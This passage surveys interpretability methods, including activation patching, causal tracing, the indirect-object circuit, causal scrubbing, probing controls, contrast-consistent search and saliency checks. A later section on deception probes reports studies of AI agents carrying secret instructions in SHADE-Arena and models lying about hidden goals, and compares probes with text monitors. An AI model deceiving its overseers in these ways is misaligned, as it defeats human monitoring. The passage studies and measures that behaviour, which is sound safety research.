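The operation on the network is the same as in activation patching, but the test is stricter. Vig and colleagues measured how much the output changed, whereas Geiger's group checked whether it changed to the specific answer that a hypothesis predicted. However, researchers have to guess which activation matches which variable, and if they guess wrong, they may miss structure that exists.

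The theory behind this is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network. Geiger's group built on Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's work on causal models. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present a generalised version as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

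### Causal tracing and the misplaced credit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), known as ROME after its method for editing facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where a model stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". In a procedure they called *causal tracing*, the researchers ran such prompts normally, then with random noise added to the model's initial representation of the subject ("The Space Needle"), and then with the same noise but one activation restored to its value from the normal run. They calculated the effect of restoring the activation using Pearl's formula for the indirect effect, with the probability of the correct answer as the outcome.

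Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. These figures can't be added across layers, because a restored activation also feeds every later layer, so the effects overlap.

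Meng and colleagues used noise to remove the fact, so they did not use a matched second prompt. After the measurement, they edited the weights of one MLP module so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. They left out the direct effect because they had found it noisy and uninformative, which they said agreed with the results of Vig and colleagues. Readers therefore can't compare the sum of the direct and indirect effects with the total effect, as was done in the example above.

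Nanda's guide mistakenly credited the ROME paper with activation patching. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, Vig's and Geiger's groups had developed the technique earlier. The ROME paper itself cites Pearl for mediation analysis and Vig and colleagues for showing that it suits language models. Yonatan Belinkov, the NLP researcher who complained in 2023 about missing citations, is a co-author of both the gender-bias paper and the ROME paper. Nanda has since changed the attribution. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cites Vig and colleagues and treats "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for the same technique.

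They also found little consensus on how to carry it out, and tested how the choice of score and the way of corrupting the prompt affect the results. The lack of consensus matters more for the quality of the evidence than the attribution does, because two papers can both report "patching" but have measured different things.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Ordinary patching changes everything that comes after the patched head, so if the score moves, the head may have acted on the output directly or through later heads. Pearl had already defined *path-specific effects* to separate such routes. They measure what happens when a change travels only along chosen paths and every other path carries its old value. Vig and colleagues recommended studying these effects as a next step for language models, and Meng and colleagues used a version of the method when they froze MLP modules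 to see which effects depended on those modules.

Wang and colleagues generalised the work of Vig's group into path patching, which turned the idea into a search procedure. After finding the Name Mover Heads, they patched only the paths from earlier heads into the part of the Name Mover Heads that determines where they attend. Four heads stood out, and they named these S-Inhibition Heads because they lower attention to the subject, John. They then looked for the heads that feed into those four, and kept working back towards the input in the same way.

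Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-Inhibition Heads signal *which* name occurs twice or *where* it first occurs, using sentences that changed one signal and kept the other. Both mattered, but position mattered more. The earlier heads that feed the S-Inhibition Heads seemed to supply only the position. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried a different position caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Replacing them with outputs that differed only in the names caused less than 8% of that drop. This is the kind of control that *What Would Falsify It?* asks for.

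To score the finished circuit $C$, they replaced everything outside it with averages and compared its mean logit difference, $F(C)$, with that of the full model, $F(M) = 3.56$. The circuit came within 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's logit, came within 0.1, so the cruder explanation scores better on faithfulness alone.

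Completeness is a harder test. If researchers remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still behave alike, so

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$ in the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues sampled. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gap stayed small for their circuit and was much larger for the simple one. When they searched for the worst case, head by head, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, and the simple circuit did about equally badly. Most of the worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say why those combinations mattered.

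These tests address interactions that single-head patching can hide. For example, knocking out all the Name Mover Heads together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, they added an extra mention of John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%. The prediction succeeded, though they admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. They say they skipped some checks on the earlier heads for lack of time. All their main results come from 15 sentence templates.

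The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main groups of heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be recalling it from its training data.

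### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Redwood Research also developed a way to test a whole explanation at once. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observed in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that MI researchers had done little work on measuring how well an interpretation explains a behaviour. They reasoned that an explanation implies which activations a researcher can swap without changing the behaviour.

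Suppose the explanation is that a head's output depends only on where the repeated name first occurs. The researcher replaces that output with the head's output on another sentence, with different names and a different shop, in which the repeated name first occurs in the same position. Anything the explanation treats as irrelevant can come from any sentence. The researcher makes all these swaps together and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied this method to a small language model's induction behaviour and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

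A reader of Casper's *EIS V* noticed that causal scrubbing resembles Geiger's work. The resemblance is obvious, since both methods turn an explanation into swaps of activations and check the result. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they knew Geiger's work well before writing their post and thought their own work was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite his.

So the researchers knew of the earlier work but didn't cite it. The claim that the two methods differ also holds up. In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted, whereas in causal scrubbing, the researcher keeps the variable fixed, swaps everything else and checks that the output stays the same. Scrubbing is therefore better at exposing parts that an explanation wrongly leaves out, but worse at exposing explanations that include too much.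 For example, if someone claims that a head depends on every word of the sentence, the replacement can only come from an identical sentence, so the explanation passes trivially.

### What was old and what was new

Activation patching did not originate in mechanistic interpretability. Causal mediation analysis, an older framework, supplied the formulas for the effects of single components, sets of components and paths, and showed that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. By 2020, NLP researchers had used it to study transformers, with random-weight controls and joint interventions.

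The newer work mostly contributed ways to build and test whole explanations. Vig and colleagues identified which heads carried gender bias but did not give an algorithm that linked them. Wang and colleagues traced a chain of heads from the names to the output, tested what some of those heads passed on, and searched for combinations of heads that would contradict their account. Their completeness test also checks for interactions more thoroughly than comparing direct and indirect effects one head at a time. Nanda's guide and the causal scrubbing post can fairly be criticized for not crediting earlier work, but there is little sign that the circuit work suffered from missing a lesson from mediation analysis.

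### Describing the field in terms of mediators

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use causal mediation analysis to reorganise the whole field of mechanistic interpretability, which they treat as the search for causal graphs that explain how a model's internal computations mediate its outputs. On this view, the field is much older than the Circuits thread. They suggest its first study may have been the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, because its authors inspected every weight and activation of a small network to see what rules it had learned.

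Most surveys group studies by method. Mueller and colleagues group them by the unit that researchers intervene on:

| Mediator | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, or their attention and MLP parts | Few enough to test one by one | Hard to interpret |
| Neurons and attention heads | Fairly precise, and easy to list | Often hard to interpret, and sometimes too many to test |
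| Directions that combine many neurons | Precise and easier to interpret | Researchers usually have to train another model to find them, and the result may not be faithful to the original |

Framing interpretability studies as causal mediation analysis makes it easier to see when two of them share a weakness. A circuit study and a causal abstraction study may look different, but if both use attention heads as their units, both will be harder to interpret when one head has several functions. The framing also separates finding a unit from showing that it matters. For example, training a sparse autoencoder gives only correlational evidence about its features until someone intervenes on them, and even then, patching a direction can give misleading results.

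Mueller and colleagues propose judging mediators by how few components an explanation needs, how wide a range of inputs it covers, whether it explains only the behaviour in question, and how faithful it is to the model. Researchers often measure faithfulness but rarely test explanations on new kinds of input. They tend to assume that a small, faithful explanation is also specific to the behaviour, which Mueller and colleagues say still needs checking.

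Shared vocabulary doesn't by itself make results comparable. Mueller and colleagues warn that the replacement value strongly affects which components look important. Two studies could therefore report different "indirect effects" for the same head because one used noise and the other used a matched prompt. Mueller and colleagues leave the details to an appendix because their survey is about the choice of mediator.

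## Probing classifiers and their controls

A probe reads a network's activations but, unlike activation patching, doesn't change what the network computes, so even an accurate probe can't show that the network uses the property it predicts. The network may not even have computed that property. A probe that predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy may have learned them during its own training, which a flexible probe can do as long as the activations identify the word.

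NLP researchers ran into these problems early and developed several checks, most of them between 2018 and 2020. Critics charge that safety researchers trained probes without these checks.

### Untrained networks

The simplest check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. Their probes predicted parts of speech and "supertags", much finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. Probes on an untrained LSTM scored within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained model for parts of speech and within 8 for supertags.

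Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. An untrained LSTM still mixes neighbouring words into each activation, so a probe with enough labelled data can learn which combinations of words go with which tag. Two further results support this. When trained on only 1% of the probe's data, a probe on the untrained network did worse than guessing each word's most common tag. Probes also identified neighbouring words more accurately from untrained LSTMs than from any trained model.

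Transformers have the same problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, a model that fills in missing words, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe could still predict sentiment better than chance. This is possible because random weights need not erase which words a sentence contains, and a word like "awful" is strong evidence of sentiment. They propose testing every interpretability result against a randomised copy of the network, which they consider a very low bar. Applied to probing, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

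### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tag 17. A network trained on English has no reason to learn such pairings, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined

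$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In an invented example, probe A scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control, a selectivity of 4 points, while probe B scores 95% and 70%, a selectivity of 25. Probe A is more accurate but provides weaker evidence about the network, because it does almost as well when the labels are meaningless. Probe B is much worse at memorising, so its 95% is stronger evidence that the activations reflect grammar. The control measures how much a probe can memorise, not how much it did memorise on the real task, so probe A's selectivity doesn't show that only 4 points of its accuracy come from the network.

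On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

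Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that the probe can recognise words more easily there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels in a control task. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap, which measures selectivity, made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests pointed the opposite way. If the assumption held, a probe would learn random labels equally well from any representation, but its accuracy on them can also depend on how clearly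 the activations identify each word. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute score.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

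$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of examples sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label at 99% costs about 0.014 bits. A probe that finds the pattern early therefore produces a short code, while one that has to memorise most of the data produces a long code, even if both end up equally accurate.

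On ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random tags. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96,000 and 515,000 bits. On the layer below, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still almost twice as long. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none produced a shorter code for them.

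The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, trained ELMo had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192,000 bits, compared with 95.7% and 294,000 bits for a version with random weights above the word vectors. These results don't show whether the network uses parts of speech.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the network's activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy. Because any deletion might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of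 random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT seems to rely on part-of-speech information here, since removing it hurt performance far more than removing random directions did. The probe could also detect where phrases start, with accuracy well above the 59.3% from always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not hurt performance.

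Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations, such as subject or object, are also important, but their results barely support this. Deleting these relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30. When they restored the true relations and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the deletion had removed other information as well. In a second experiment, where BERT had to predict hidden words, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed the relations or random directions.

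The result for phrases is also limited because the information was removed just before the final prediction, so earlier layers may already have used it. When words were hidden, removing information about phrase starts caused a drop of 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions.

### Contrast-consistent search

Perhaps the best-known probe from AI-safety research is contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is false and no human can label the right answer. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They ran the model on both, then subtracted the average activation for each ending so that the probe couldn't simply read the last word. A linear probe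 turned the two activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each text was true. They trained it to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Training uses no labels. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

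Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In the most suggestive test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, according to a footnote in the paper, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was misleading.

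In *EIS V*, Casper objected to calling the method "unsupervised", since it needs pairs of statements in which one is true and the other false, and preferred "self-supervised". He also complained that the paper didn't engage with the probing literature, where others had already trained probes without labels.

The older controls, such as control tasks and description length, would probably not have exposed a problem, because they mainly guard against probes that memorise their labels and CCS is trained without labels. An untrained network would have been a more useful comparison, and an intervention could have tested whether the model uses the direction CCS finds. The most serious problem was that the CCS objective doesn't single out truth.

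Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, first tested probes with random weights, a baseline the original paper had left out. Because the scoring method swaps "yes" and "no" whenever accuracy falls below 50%, even a random probe can beat chance. Random probes were very accurate, although CCS did better. He then ran CCS repeatedly, each time forbidding the directions it had already found. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after the first round and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. So there are at least 20 directions that could be the model's "beliefs", and CCS provides no basis for choosing among them.

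Roger also found that the loss on new data was sometimes above 0.2. A probe can get 0.2 by outputting 0.4 for every input, since $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$. CCS was therefore often accurate without being consistent. In its favour, a single CCS probe worked well across all the datasets, so it wasn't just detecting a different quirk in each one.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) give a proof that explains why so many probes can fit. A probe can track any yes-no feature of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, by outputting $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. Both terms of the loss are then zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can represent such a feature, or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

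Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the trained probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They concede that the probe might track only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion itself.

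CCS's answers also largely agreed with those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. In the original paper, a PCA-based method had already scored nearly as well as CCS, with 70.1% against 71.2%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that CCS works only if the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

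Farquhar and colleagues compare their proof to Locatello's 2019 proof about the limits of learning from unlabelled data, so the charge that an earlier lesson was lost is stronger here than it was for superposition. But much of the criticism came from other safety researchers, who published it within about a year.

### Studies that intervened

Other researchers followed their probes with interventions. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes could decode the position of the discs from its activations, and did much worse on a network with random weights. They then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using the information the probe had decoded.

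In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark similarly found directions that separated simple true statements from false ones. Shifting the activations along those directions made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Some directions that classified statements about equally well had very different effects on the model, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. These interventions provide stronger evidence than CCS had. Still, a direction that changes how the model treats statements could represent what people commonly believe rather than what is true, and tests on simple facts can't distinguish the two.

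### Linear probes and monitors

One defence of safety researchers' probes is that they are usually linear, and so too simple to learn much themselves. Hewitt and Liang's results partly support this, since their linear probe was far more selective than the one with a hidden layer, but it still got 71.2% accuracy on random tags. CCS is also linear, and it learned to detect the word "banana". Using a simple probe limits memorisation, but it doesn't help when two features are correlated in the training data. A probe's simplicity is also irrelevant to whether the model uses the information, as the linear probes for phrase starts showed.

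Another defence is that a monitor only has to predict well. That supports the claim that a probe is useful on data like its test data, but not the claim that the model has an internal representation of truth or knows more than it says. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of why probes and model outputs disagree, Casper argued that hidden knowledge is probably not why probes beat models' own answers. Probes seemed to do better because they were better calibrated, since a probe learns from many examples while the model answers without any. But he also found that combining the two makes a better lie detector than either alone, so a monitor can be useful even if hidden knowledge doesn't explain the probe's advantage.

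A monitor still has to avoid shortcuts that stop working when the data change. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies in a small language model's answers about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the wording of the template that produced the lies. Testing on a new topic can't rule this out if the template stays the same.

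### Probes for deception and truthfulness in 2026

Safety researchers now know the older checks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), supported by the AI-safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, cites Hewitt and Liang. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, also cites them. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has sections on control tasks, selectivity and amnesic probing. But papers that cite a control don't always run it.

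*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To check this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

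For truth probes, the training labels can be a bigger problem than memorisation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on prompts that call for the true answer. Training a probe to detect truth is then the same as training it to detect the prescribed answer, because the labels are identical. When the prompt calls for a lie, the labels become opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to one. An earlier study reported an AUROC of 0.374 for a truth probe under prompted deception, which looks like failure but could equally be read as 0.626 for detecting the prescribed answer. In one experiment, two probes were both perfect on held-out examples where truth and the prescribed answer matched, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same examples where they conflicted. Selectivity wouldn't reveal this problem, so the training data need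 to include examples where truth and the prescribed answer differ.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by choosing its data carefully. It collects 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model believes to be false, and labels them accordingly. It also controls for transcript length and number of messages, and mixes text the model wrote with text from elsewhere, so that the probe can't use any of these as a clue. The paper often scores a probe by asking the model whether it was truthful and comparing the probe's output for "Yes" and "No", which cancels anything the context adds to both.

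Their strongest probe is itself a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, so the defence that probes are simple doesn't apply to it. The main safeguard against memorisation is to test it on tasks unlike its training data. In SHADE-Arena, where some AI agents have secret instructions to do something the user didn't ask for, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gain is small, but the probes take far less compute to run.

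Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case that no text monitor could solve. They compared two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, yet the probe flagged 94% of the lies and only 3% of the honest denials. The text can't explain this result, but the models' training still might, since a model trained to pursue a goal could process any mention of it differently, even when it isn't lying. A further control would be to have that model talk about its goal honestly and check that the probe doesn't flag it.

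## Saliency, attention and attribution scores

An *attribution score* is a numerical estimate of how much one part of an input, or one component of a network, contributed to an output. Saliency maps score every pixel of an image, and NLP researchers used to read attention weights as scores for words. Between 2018 and 2020, several studies showed that both could look convincing without reflecting what the network relied on. MI researchers now use gradient-based scores too, although Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to set his research apart from saliency maps.

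### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a saliency map explains a network's decision, it should change when the network does. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new map with the original at each step. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the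 true labels.

Plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a network or training data. A map can therefore highlight a bird just because the bird has edges.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and the other, integrated gradients, averages gradients over a series of scaled images. After several blocks of layers were randomised, both kinds of map still showed the bird, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the originals. A score's sign shows whether the pixel counts for or against the class. The signs stopped correlating almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which someone judging the maps by eye could have missed.

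*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version, so failing the original test doesn't prove that a method's maps are unrelated to the network on every task. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

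### The debate over attention

Before transformers, many text classifiers processed text with a recurrent network and then averaged the activations at each word, using attention weights. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map to show which words mattered.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. If they do, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

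On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low correlations, because its activation at one word can contain information about all the others. Transformers also mix information between words, so the same warning applies to them.

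Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Going by the original weights, the word "waste" was largely responsible for the prediction on one negative review. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006, and a search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. They found such alternative weights for many texts. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, moving attention away from a few words did change the prediction, probably because those words largely determine it.

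Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom because the average IMDb review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the output is a single number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first made all the attention weights equal to test whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by less than 0.01, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. They also retrained the models with eight random seeds to measure how much the weights varied from seed to seed. The weights varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace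 found for those patients less surprising.

For a third test, they trained a simple model that looks at each word in isolation, and supplied it with attention weights from elsewhere. They also trained an "adversary", a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The simple model's F1 scores were:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
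|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights carry information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show which words the original model used. The adversary's weights worked much worse, except on the anaemia dataset.

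But the adversarial models did imitate the original's predictions. On IMDb, one reached an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original, with attention that differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The difference was smaller than with substitute attention chosen separately for each text, but it confirmed that two models can make the same predictions with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded this and found the correlation results convincing. They defended the modest claim that attention weights aren't arbitrary and can offer *an* explanation, though not the only one.

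*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose, instead of attention. So some NLP researchers were recommending saliency two years after Adebayo's tests. Because of this debate, circuit researchers have to back up a head's attention pattern with an intervention, as Wang and colleagues did for their Name Mover Heads.

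### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that much of this confusion came from treating two properties as one. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may leave a judge worse off than no explanation.

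They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking explanations more, and so make better decisions, though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. User performance therefore can't measure faithfulness. People's ratings of explanations can't either, because someone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need an explanation. They also ruled out comparing explanations with human answers, because that rewards an explanation for matching what the model *should* have done.

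Faithfulness is hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on three assumptions: that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, and that different parts of an input contribute independently. They didn't endorse these assumptions, and the first is especially doubtful. If two models can reach the same answers through different reasoning, their attention could differ and still be faithful in both.

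Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive to keep refuting methods with counterexamples, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find a case where it fails. They wanted researchers to measure *how* faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. Circuit researchers do report degrees of faithfulness, but they usually measure how well the circuit performs, and a circuit can perform well even if the explanation of what its heads do is wrong.

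### Attribution patching

Exact activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Nanda proposed *attribution patching*, which uses two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) to estimate the effect of patching each activation.

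Let $M(a)$ be the model's score, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation $a$, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Real patching measures $M(a') - M(a)$, where $a'$ is the activation's value on another prompt. If the change is small, the score follows nearly a straight line between the two, so

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a).$$

The estimate multiplies the difference between the activations by the gradient. The method is fast because one backward pass yields $\nabla M$ for every activation. Nanda estimated a roughly 30,000-fold speedup for patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

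This is almost the same calculation as a saliency map. If $a$ is a pixel and $a'$ is zero, the right-hand side is minus the gradient times the pixel's value, one of the methods that Adebayo's group had tested. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore have good reason to say that the MI community abandoned its early aim of distinguishing itself from saliency. Nanda acknowledged earlier gradient methods but knew of no earlier work that used gradients to approximate patching. Kramár, Nanda and colleagues later traced the formula to papers from 2016 and 2017.

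The estimate can miss an effect entirely or overstate it. Suppose the score is $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, and a patch moves $a$ from 2 to 0. The score falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is $(0-2)\times 0 = 0$. If the patch instead moves $a$ from 0 to 2, the gradient at 0 is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true change of 1.

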